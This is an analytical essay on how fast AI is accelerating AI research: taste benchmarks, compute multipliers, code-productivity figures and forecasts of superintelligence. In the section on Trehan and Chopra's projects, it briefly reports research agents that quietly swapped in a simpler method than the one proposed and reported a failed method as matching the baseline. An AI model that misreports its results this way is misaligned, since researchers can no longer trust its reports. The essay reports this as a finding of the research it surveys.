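| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Hiding the score roughly halved both multipliers, but neither drop is statistically significant with only four problems. Both models nearly always built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data it selected as likely to resemble the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data for testing, and the results often predicted the final score poorly.

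The experts never worked on the version with hidden scores, so these results compare models that couldn't see their scores with experts who could. Experts would probably also have done worse without seeing their scores, so the models might have kept their position relative to people, or even improved it. Both models' results dropped by similar amounts, so there is no sign that progress is slower on the harder version, but two models are very few for judging a trend.

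### From one processor to an AI company

Jaffe and Sherburn list several reasons why the result may not apply to research at the leading AI companies. All the test problems fit on a single processor, and scoring a solution usually takes less than ten minutes. Nobody has to coordinate with other researchers or decide which problem is worth solving. An experiment at a leading company can occupy thousands of processors for weeks, and the team may disagree about what the result means.

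Other factors may make AI look worse than it is. Jaffe and Sherburn did little to optimise how the models worked. Each attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's, so they could have run several and kept the best for less than the cost of one expert attempt. Companies may also not yet have trained their models specifically to choose experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in the multiplier of any one model. The trend held up in most of their checks. For example, when they left out the two newest models, the doubling time stayed at about three months, although the evidence for a change in pace weakened somewhat. But the fast period covers less than a year, and doubling every three months can't last long on such small problems. After another year at that rate, the best model's multiplier would be about 37. Taken literally, that means the model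 would match the expert's 40 hours of work in just over an hour, which might leave time for only a few training runs.

### What the rate does to two forecasts

Forecasters had been guessing how quickly AI's research taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the rate, put it into two existing forecasts, and called the results naive extrapolations.

Both forecasts track general ability, so Jaffe and Sherburn first compared the multiplier with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points on the index. Kokotajlo's parameters for the AI Futures Model from August 2026 imply a doubling about every 8 points. The table shows how the faster rate changes the model's results, including how often better taste alone would keep research accelerating (a taste-only singularity).

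| AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's parameters | Original rate | TasteVal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Besides Kokotajlo's other parameters, the new figures depend on three assumptions. The first is that the recent rate of improvement continues throughout the forecast. The second is that this rate is the same for research at AI companies as for small problems on one processor. The third is that the parts of taste the test leaves out, such as picking problems, improve as fast as the parts it measures.

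The measured rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling. That range includes the 8 points that Kokotajlo's parameters already implied. Before GPT-5.2, a doubling took 15.7 points, about half as fast as he assumed, so the forecast moves earlier only if the later, faster rate better predicts future progress. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, who make the AI Futures Model, supported the design of the test, so it isn't a fully independent check on their assumptions.

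The second forecast, by Cunningham and colleagues, left out taste. It put AI's effect on research effort at about 9% per ECI point, short of the 15.4% that self-sustaining progress requires. If taste improves at the measured rate, it makes experiment compute about 15.1% more productive per point, just under that threshold. At the slow end of the interval, the gain would be only 8% per point.

Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that with this extra effect, progress would sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better AI researchers. This holds only if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range. If experiments also take more than about 30% of the spending, progress doesn't sustain itself anywhere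 in the range.

### Judging proposals before anyone runs them

The assumption that all parts of taste improve together may be wrong, because models do much worse on some other tests of research judgement. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE* (2026), tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. None of the other models did clearly better than chance. *TASTE* estimates that another researcher would agree 77% of the time.

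An AI model wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. At first the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. They often disagreed about whether a technique would work, or weighed importance and novelty differently, and in 17% of the disagreements one of them had misread the proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was highly confident after the discussion and had given scores at least two points apart.

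A reader of the forum post on *TASTE* objected that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements, while the models could not. The reply accepted this but argued that varying how long the models think was more principled. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more thinking.

Nobody carried out the proposals, so agreement with researchers doesn't show that the models were right. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them. But the models also made some clear errors. Swapping the order of two proposals changed their estimated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, although the order has nothing to do with quality. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they were instructed not to focus on this.

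Feedback may partly explain the difference from TasteVal. A model that picks a poor experiment in TasteVal receives a score and can choose better next time, whereas a judge of proposals has only one attempt. If so, AI may become good at choosing experiments within a project well before it becomes good at deciding which project to start.

### Ranking and reconstructing past research

*TastyBench* (2025) tested judgement without running new experiments, using 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models to reason. Models read summaries that left out the results and chose the better project to pursue from each pair of papers. The benchmark counted the paper that had gathered citations faster as the better one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly.

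Citations also depend on how famous the authors are and how much computing power they had. All 38 papers describe work that succeeded well enough to be published, so the test can't show whether a model would recognise a project that is going to fail. No people took the test, so we can't tell from the low scores whether researchers would have done better.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI system would make the same decisions that human researchers made in 152 leading papers. At one stage, the system received a paper's central idea and had to plan the experiments. Another AI model then compared the plan with a list of the original paper's decisions, giving one point for each match and half a point for each partial match.

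The system scored an average of 0.36 out of 1 for planning experiments. It did better at stating what the experiments should establish (0.52) than at choosing data and models for them (0.31), and it often chose popular models and standard measures. It scored 0.29 for coming up with the research idea, even when only its best idea for each paper counted. It scored higher, at 0.65, for writing the paper from finished results.

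A low score here means the plan was different, not necessarily worse. The two best planners in the search for tough 3D-printed structures did about equally well with mostly different experiments. Two human researchers with the same idea would also plan different experiments, but Si and colleagues didn't measure how much their plans would differ. They mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, because newer models might have seen the papers in training, so their results don't describe the best current models.

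### Choosing the next step in real projects

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) compares models' choices of what to do next with those of the company's own researchers, who had worked with Claude on open-ended problems such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

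Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, or about 66 of the 129 moments. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026, or about 83.

These percentages don't mean the models choose better than the researchers. Suppose a researcher makes the right choice in 900 of 1,000 moments and a model does so in 600, and the model does equally well whether or not the researcher is wrong. In the 100 moments when the researcher is wrong, the model is right 60 times. The model looks better in those 100 moments, although it makes four times as many mistakes overall. Anthropic acknowledges that its choice of moments rules out a like-for-like comparison.

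The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because all the models were tested on the same moments. But nobody tried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to compare the actual result of the researcher's choice with a guess at the result of the model's. The judge may also have favoured suggestions that resembled its own. Anthropic could avoid the guesswork by restarting some of these sessions from the same point and following both the researcher's choice and the model's suggestion. It would also need to include moments when the researcher had chosen well.

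## Has faster coding made AI research faster?

People at the leading AI companies still decide which ideas to pursue, but AI now writes most of the code at some of them. Implementation has sped up before experiment selection, so these companies offer a test of how much research speeds up when only implementation gets faster. It is a rough test with no control group, and most of the data come from the companies themselves.

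Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

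### What eight times as much code implies

In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa tried to work out what this increase means for research. He defines researcher uplift as the number of times faster people would have to do all of their work to gain as much as they do from AI. The note gives his own view, which some of his colleagues disagree with.

His simplest model is a Cobb-Douglas function, which is the CES function with an elasticity of 1:

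*Y* = *N*^*β* × *O*^(1−*β*)

*Y* is research output, *N* is the amount of code, *O* is the amount of other work, and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of code grows *M*-fold and other work stays the same, output grows *M*^*β*-fold. Kwa sets *β* at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8.

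Suppose instead that coding takes 40 of a researcher's 100 hours and becomes eight times faster.

Amdahl's law: 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/8) ≈ 1.5

Cobb-Douglas: 8^0.4 ≈ 2.3

The gap comes from different assumptions about whether code can replace other work. Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the two in fixed proportions. A project that took 40 hours of coding and 60 hours of other work now takes five hours of coding and the same 60 hours of other work, so in 100 hours the researcher finishes 1.5 projects and writes 1.5 times as much code. Cobb-Douglas assumes that code can partly replace other work. The researcher still codes for 40 of the 100 hours and writes eight times as much code, perhaps testing several versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Each extra piece of code is worth less than the last, but output still rises to 2.3 times its previous level.

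Kwa also uses a more general formula:

*U* = [*β* × *g*^(*σ*−1) + 1 − *β*]^(1/(*σ*−1))

*U* is researcher uplift, *g* is how many times faster coding becomes and *σ* is how easily code and other work replace each other. At *σ* = 0 this is Amdahl's law, and as *σ* approaches 1 it becomes Cobb-Douglas. (In the earlier formula for labour and compute, Amdahl's law was *σ* = ½. The values differ because researchers can move hours from coding to other work, but they can't turn them into compute.)

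Anthropic published how much code its staff produce, not how fast they produce it, so Kwa knows neither *g* nor *σ*. But an eightfold rise in code allows only certain combinations of the two. He calculated these for a coding share of 50%:

| *σ* | How many times faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
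| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.1 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding once it gets fast. They can produce eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast, which frees nearly all their coding time for other things. If code is a good substitute, they code for most of the day and a smaller speed-up is enough. The uplift is about 2.8 in both cases. This agreement is partly luck, because the uplift depends least on how well code substitutes for other work when code output rises by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, which is close to eight.

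Strictly fixed proportions can't produce the eightfold figure. If half of the work isn't coding, even instant coding could only double the number of projects and the amount of code they need. So either code can replace some other work, or Anthropic's staff are writing a lot of code that their research doesn't need.

### How much of the new code is useful?

The estimate depends more on *β* and *M* than on *σ*. If coding took a third of researchers' time instead of half, the Cobb-Douglas uplift would be exactly 2. Kwa's claim that the uplift is probably above 2 therefore relies on a coding share he took from informal opinions.

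AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code. Kwa put the 4.4 figure into a version of the model in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and got an uplift between 1.8 and 2.1. But he doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and the newer models don't seem much wordier.

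Some new code is useful but wasn't needed very much. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming all the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. At Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so although they were useful, they didn't save the company four years.

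Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of the note, thought these problems could invalidate the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the amount of useful code has risen only about 2.5 times. With a 50% coding share, that gives an uplift of 1.6. Kwa still prefers a central estimate of about 2.5. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they keep using.

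Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The trial used much older AI, but it is a reason to be cautious about the poll in which Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends surveying employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means. In a survey, METR (2026) tried to separate how much faster people worked from how much more value they produced.

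Controlled trials have become harder to run. METR (2026) offered developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose, half of them without AI, and a growing share said they didn't want to take part on those terms. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial missed many of the people and tasks that stood to gain the most from it.

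METR (2026) had an AI model read 5,305 coding-agent transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimate how long the tasks would have taken without AI. By these estimates, AI made the tasks about 1.5 to 13 times faster. The estimates cover only tasks that the staff had chosen to do with AI, so their work as a whole probably sped up much less.

### What the companies say about their own progress

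Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which Kwa quotes, puts the gain in research speed "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the company's progress and says that most of the gain is in engineering. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) again reports no sustained doubling due to AI.

Kwa's estimate could still be right, because progress also depends on compute. He uses a formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt:

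pace of progress = researcher uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.8 makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 2.3, as in the example above, makes it 1.6 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require an uplift of 3.5. Anthropic hasn't published how it reached its figure, so outsiders can't check whether the two estimates are consistent.

Even if AI research had clearly sped up, it would be hard to attribute the change to AI. Kwa assumes that compute triples every year, which by this formula makes progress 1.6 times as fast with no help from AI coding. Anthropic points out that the length of tasks AI can complete now doubles about every four months instead of every seven, but Tom's Hardware notes that the company doesn't separate the effect of AI doing the research from the effects of more compute, more data and human work. The cognitive scientist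 Gary Marcus objected that Anthropic had shown only faster coding under human direction.

Anthropic has since started to measure how much of its research AI does, using an index introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any area measured.

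The index comes from Slack messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude's part took people no time, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The true figure could be lower because supervision takes time, or higher because Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead.

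OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives similar self-reported evidence. In mid-August, agents in its research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. Requests in one of the main channels for technical help fell, and one team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. These changes suggest that researchers were losing less time to implementation.

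There is less evidence that OpenAI's agents decide what to do. Very little of the text they produce is high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures of activity.

Experiments per researcher at OpenAI also reached a record in August 2026, but available compute had grown significantly. Researchers may have run more experiments because they could write the code faster, because they had more processors, or for both reasons.

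### More code than finished software

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports on a study of software development outside the AI companies. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

If both figures apply to the same developers, 2.8 times as much coding produced 1.3 times as many releases. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, this corresponds to a *β* of about 0.25, half of Kwa's value for research. At that value, eight times as much code would give an uplift of only 1.7. This shows that output can rise much less than coding activity, but it isn't an estimate for Anthropic, because the 180% increase is an upper figure and a release is not a research result.

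### When agents do the whole project

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) tested whether agents that code well can finish research projects by themselves. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents completed all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two projects are very few, but the results suggest that coding is not the main obstacle to AI research.

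*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four earlier attempts and gives more detail on what went wrong. AI agents proposed ideas, formed hypotheses, planned experiments, wrote the code and evaluated the results. People chose the four ideas to pursue and stepped in at several points.

| Project | Where it ended | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation between AI agents that haven't met | Running the experiment | The coding agent wrote a simplified version and kept returning to an outdated library |
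| Planning in an unpredictable simulated world | Evaluating the results | The coding agent dropped the proposed method, and the test was too easy |
| A new way to train a model of the world | Evaluating the results | The plan assumed a fixed set of data, but the baseline has to collect data as it learns |
| Detecting prompts designed to get around safety rules | Published | A person had to point out unusable output |

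The planning project shows how a poor choice of experiment can waste the coding that follows, however fast it is. The agents recommended a method for an experiment limited to six hours on one processor, even though experts had warned that the method would need a lot of computing. The training program completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, so the coding agent replaced the method with a simpler one. The replacement and the baseline both got nearly perfect scores on a simple game, so the experiment couldn't show which was better.

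The agents were also poor at noticing failure. In the world-model project, they reported that the new method matched the baseline, although the baseline had scored less than a tenth of its published result. Agents that mistake failure for success can't use their extra speed to choose better experiments.

Trehan and Chopra tried each idea only once or twice, and they used models from 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models code better and may also judge results better. The published paper shows that the agents could sometimes complete the whole process. It appeared at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

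Anthropic reports a more successful project from April 2026, in which agents designed every experiment. The question was whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of compute.

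People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Still, the agents did far better than the people on the same measure. The agents could see from the score after each experiment whether they were getting closer, whereas those in the planning project had no sign that their test was too easy. This fits the results from TasteVal, where the newest models matched or beat experts on small problems with a visible score.

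The models' judgement seems weaker in ordinary research sessions. Anthropic examined 127 moments at which its researchers had chosen well, in addition to those at which they had taken a wrong turn. An AI judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of the 127 cases. Coding agents may therefore save a researcher days of implementation but help little in choosing what to implement.

### Compute, review and delay

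Useful code may not speed up research if there isn't enough compute to run it. An episode at OpenAI suggests that its researchers have more experiments to run than processors to run them on. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The next week, the compute used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved other models' experiments onto the freed processors, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The compute didn't sit idle for lack of code, though this doesn't show how valuable the replacement experiments were.

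Humans also have to review the code, and Anthropic says this has become a new bottleneck. Suppose that ten of the researcher's 40 coding hours go on review, and only the work done in the other 30 becomes eight times faster. By Amdahl's law, the total speed-up falls from 1.5 to 1.4 times. If the researcher also writes eight times as much code and reviews all of it at the old speed, review alone takes 80 hours.

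Companies can hand some of this work to AI as well. Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code. When the company applied this review to past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website, though people or other tests would have had to find the rest.

Some of the gain may not have reached released models yet. Suppose a better training method takes six months to reach a finished model. A model released in the second quarter of 2026 would then contain research from the end of 2025, when Anthropic's engineers wrote 2.5 times as much code as before, rather than the later figure of eight times. With a 50% coding share, Greenblatt's formula implies that progress would have been about 1.3 times as fast at the end of 2025, compared with 1.8 times for the later figure.

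If faster coding has had a limited effect mainly because its benefits are delayed, models released over the following year should improve faster than the growth in compute alone would explain. If much of the extra code has little value, waiting won't increase the effect.

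## Can choosing and carrying out be separated?

If we say that choice supplied 44% of a speed-up, we assume that choosing experiments and carrying them out are separate inputs, and that either could change while the other stayed the same. There are good reasons to doubt this. An idea produces a result only after somebody has implemented it, researchers learn to choose by running experiments, and an experiment that takes few resources needs less careful choosing than one that takes many.

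### One idea, many programs

A researcher may drop a good idea because the code used to test it was bad. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much the verdict on an idea depends on the particular program that tests it. They started from short descriptions of how to improve a standard program that sorts table rows into classes, for example by filtering the columns or stopping the training early. Each description specified the idea but left some details open. AI agents then implemented the descriptions repeatedly in separate sessions, making 3,048 attempts across 31 tasks. Some agents had tight limits on model calls and code repairs, while others worked more freely.

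In the last and largest round, programs written for the same idea had a standard deviation in accuracy of about one percentage point, counting only those that an AI judge considered faithful to the description. Random variation in training explains little of this, since 69–83% of programs scored exactly the same in three training runs. Among programs for the same idea, those that did better on one part of the data tended to do better on another, so the code itself made a difference.

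One point matters if the ideas are close together in quality. Suppose the true quality of ideas has a standard deviation of *s*, programs for the same idea have a standard deviation of *c*, and a researcher averages *n* programs per idea. The correlation between the average score and the idea's true quality is then

*r* = *s* / √(*s*² + *c*²/*n*)

This is the predictive validity of the test, as in drug screening. If *s* and *c* are both one point, a single program gives a validity of 0.71 and five programs give 0.91. If ideas differ by three points instead, a single program gives 0.95.

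Ning and colleagues planned four main tests in advance. For each way of working, they compared judging ideas by a single program with judging them by the average of five, and the best of three programs with the average of three. They found no clear difference in the quality of the ideas chosen in any of the four tests (adjusted *p* of at least 0.56). But the intervals allow a loss of about 0.3 points from relying on one program, and the chosen ideas were worth only 0.1 to 0.35 points on average, so the results don't prove that one program is enough.

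The team did find a difference in a secondary comparison, also planned in advance. They chose an idea by the average score of its five programs, then compared the best of those programs with new ones written from the same description.

| Gain over the standard program, in points | Agents with tight limits | Freer agents |
|---|---|---|
| Best program for the chosen idea | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| New programs for the same idea | 0.10 | 0.35 |
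| Difference (95% interval) | 0.38 (0.08–0.82) | 0.45 (0.05–1.12) |

More than half of the winning program's gain disappeared when someone reimplemented the idea from scratch. But a few tasks account for most of that loss. The median difference was only 0.03 points for the limited agents and 0.02 for the freer ones. Among faithful programs, the freer agents' average difference was 0.33 points, but it fell to 0.01 when the team left out one task.

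Researchers can reduce this kind of error by implementing an idea more than once. In the study, writing and checking a new program took about three times as long as another training run, but was still the better use of the time. The error makes good choices harder to recognise, but choice and execution are still separate. The A-Lab dispute was similar, since nobody could tell whether a recipe was a good choice without first agreeing on what the robot had made.

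### Ideas that looked better on paper

Experts also rate ideas differently once somebody has carried them out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, gave 43 researchers one idea each for a new way of prompting language models. Other researchers had written 19 of the ideas and an AI system had written 24, and the team assigned them at random within each participant's preferred topics. The participants spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the papers, and the team compared these scores with earlier scores for the proposals alone.

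| Average score out of 10 | Proposal | Finished project |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones. They also ended up lower, although that difference isn't significant when each idea counts once.

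Poor execution is unlikely to explain the drop. Reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same score for faithfulness to the idea. Participants changed about three details per idea, such as the dataset or the baseline, and kept the core method. In six projects based on AI-generated ideas, they used automatic scoring instead of the planned human raters, but excluding those six did not change the conclusion. Part of the drop may come from stricter reviewing, because reviewers of the finished papers considered experimental design and missing comparisons, which reviewers of the proposals mostly ignored.

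The study shows that people can't reliably judge a choice before it is carried out, and it also shows how to separate choosing from carrying out. Similar researchers carried out the human and AI ideas, so the difference between the groups comes mainly from the ideas. Si and colleagues excluded one project because its idea was so vague that the participant had to invent the details of the method. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the scores are weak evidence about the ideas of current models.

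### Learning to choose by running experiments

A critic of the AI Futures Model argued that taste comes from experience with experiments. If so, a laboratory that doubles its throughput today may also choose better experiments next year. A study that attributes all of next year's gain to better choices would then leave out the contribution of the earlier increase in throughput.

How much this matters depends on how taste goes out of date. Let *T* be taste and *X* throughput, so that progress is *T* × *X*, and let each experiment add an amount *a* to taste. Suppose first that researchers lose a fixed share *d* of their taste each year, for example because people leave. Taste settles where gains equal losses:

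*aX* = *dT*, so *T* = *aX*/*d*

Doubling throughput eventually doubles taste as well, and progress becomes four times as fast. Now suppose instead that taste goes out of date only because the field moves on, so that the share lost each year is *b* times the rate of progress:

*aX* = *b* × *TX* × *T*, so *T* = √(*a*/*b*)

Throughput cancels out. A laboratory that runs twice as many experiments learns twice as fast, but its old rules of thumb also go out of date twice as fast, so progress only doubles. Real fields probably lie somewhere between these cases.

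AI systems can learn through practice to choose what to try, even when another system does the implementing. In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), one model suggests ideas and another writes the code. Training the first model with reinforcement learning raised the pair's average score from 53.2 to 58.4 out of 100 on tasks not used in training.

A system can also learn from practice to choose safer ideas. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes a system that learned from the results of its own ideas. The average result improved, but the best result did not, and the ideas became simpler and more alike. Ideas with longer reasoning behind them were harder to execute, so the system may have learned more about which ideas it could implement than about which were worth trying.

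That project's disappointing result can be read as a failure of choice or a failure of execution, and two AI models that had to recommend the next step differed on what to fix. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended changing how the system learned to generate ideas. GPT-OSS 120B recommended a better execution agent, so that complex ideas would have a chance of working, which matched the direction the project's researchers had given.

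A laboratory can learn from experiments that others ran. The A-Lab made 30 of its 36 targets with initial recipes based on procedures that other chemists had published. Learning also takes time, so a test lasting a few days can treat taste as roughly fixed. Such a test measures the immediate effect of faster execution but misses any improvement in taste that faster execution brings over the following years.

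### What a written plan leaves out

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how British laboratories in the early 1970s tried to copy the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser developed by a Canadian laboratory. In *The TEA Set* (1974) he reported that no laboratory had built a working one from written sources alone. The successful laboratories had all been in contact with people who had built a working laser, and help from someone who knew about the laser but had never built one wasn't enough.

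Some of the missing knowledge was hard to write down, and people had some of it without knowing. A wiring diagram shows which parts to connect but not how long the wires can be, and this kind of laser can fail to work if they are too long. A builder who copied the layout of a working laser could get the length right without knowing that it mattered.

All of these laboratories had chosen to build this laser, but they differed in whether they could do it. Collins's case is therefore a fairly clear example of execution varying while the choice stays the same. Choosing and carrying out are harder to separate when practical knowledge also guides the choice. Someone who has spent months adjusting a laser may know which experiments it is suitable for, and would choose less well with only a written report of its results.

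In AI research, the finished program records many details that a plan omits, and anyone can copy it exactly. Ning and colleagues found an average gap of less than half a percentage point between the winning programs and new ones written from descriptions, which gives an idea of how much can get lost when only the description is passed on. Their tasks were simple enough for a description to cover most of what matters. Training a large model involves many more small decisions, so a short plan for it probably leaves out more.

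### When experiments are cheap

Good researchers put less thought into an experiment that takes little time or money. Suppose an experiment has a one in ten chance of giving the result a researcher needs, and an hour of thought beforehand raises the chance to one in five. That hour cuts the average number of experiments she needs from ten to five.

| Time per experiment | Total without thinking | Total with an hour's thought each time |
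|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 100 hours | 55 hours |
| Half an hour | 5 hours | 7.5 hours |

A researcher should think first when experiments take ten hours, and just run them when they take half an hour. Equipment that shortens the experiments this much then doubles the number she needs, even though she is as good at choosing as before. Anyone who compared only the number of experiments would wrongly conclude that she had become half as good at choosing them.

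A laboratory that can run experiments fast enough can try every option instead of choosing among them. In the chemistry game described earlier, the planner found the best of 1,728 reaction conditions within 50 experiments. If each reaction takes an hour and the planner waits for each result before choosing the next experiment, the search takes up to 50 hours. A robot that runs 96 reactions at once could test all 1,728 conditions in 18 hours. It would use about 35 times as much material as the 50 experiments, so choosing would still save money.

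Exhaustive search becomes impractical as the number of possibilities grows. Testing every combination of ten variables with five settings each would take the same robot more than 11 years. Fast execution can therefore replace choosing only within a small, well-defined search, and people or planners still have to make the larger choices. Any estimate of the value of choosing well applies only for a given amount of time per experiment.

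### Are coding and taste one skill?

Choosing experiments and writing code may also draw on the same ability. Debugging is a small research loop, and a coding task that takes months requires deciding what to build and what to try first. On this view, "taste" is mostly a name for good judgement on long, vague tasks, and an AI system will acquire it as it gets better at longer coding tasks.

Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison of compute multipliers with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index provides some support for this. Two straight lines, one for models before GPT-5.2 and one for GPT-5.2 and later models, account for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of the multiplier. A model's general ability therefore predicts its multiplier well.

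But nearly all of AI models' abilities have improved over the same years, so almost any two would rise together. The multiplier has also risen much more per index point since GPT-5.2, which would be odd if it measured the same skill as the index. And models that code very well did little better than chance at predicting which safety proposals researchers would prefer.

Even if choosing experiments and carrying them out depend on the same skill, their effects on research speed can still be counted separately. For example, a more able researcher may need half as many experiments and also prepare each one twice as fast. A shared skill would be a bigger problem for the forecasts. Several of them predict that AI will automate coding years before it has good research taste, but that gap could be short if coding and taste are one skill applied to tasks of different sizes.

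### When one agent does both jobs

If choosing experiments and carrying them out depend heavily on each other, giving them to separate agents should make research worse. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with Claude Opus 4.8. In the normal version of TasteVal, one copy of the model chose the experiments and another wrote the code. In the other version, a single agent did everything and could read its own code and logs. Each version had 48 attempts, six on each of the eight problems.

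| | Two agents | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier (95% interval) | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 0.80 (0.38–1.80) |
| Average spending on AI per attempt | $190 | $101 |

The two-agent version was 1.05 times as efficient with processor time, so on average the split did no visible harm. This is the best available evidence that choosing experiments and carrying them out can be separated in AI research.

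The interval for that ratio runs from 0.69 to 1.67, though. To get as far as one agent gets in 40 processor-hours, two agents would need 58 at the lower end of the interval and 24 at the upper end. The 31% loss at the lower end is too large to ignore when the best model's advantage over the experts is a factor of 2.3. The average could also combine a loss on some problems with a gain on others, and eight problems are too few to tell.

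The single agent also worked differently, doing about three times as many training runs but scoring its work half as often. It was slightly more likely to chase random fluctuations in the score. It reached the same result by another route, which fits the idea that researchers choose differently when they control the execution themselves. The comparison wasn't perfectly even, though, because the separate coding agent ran at a lower reasoning setting than the single agent.

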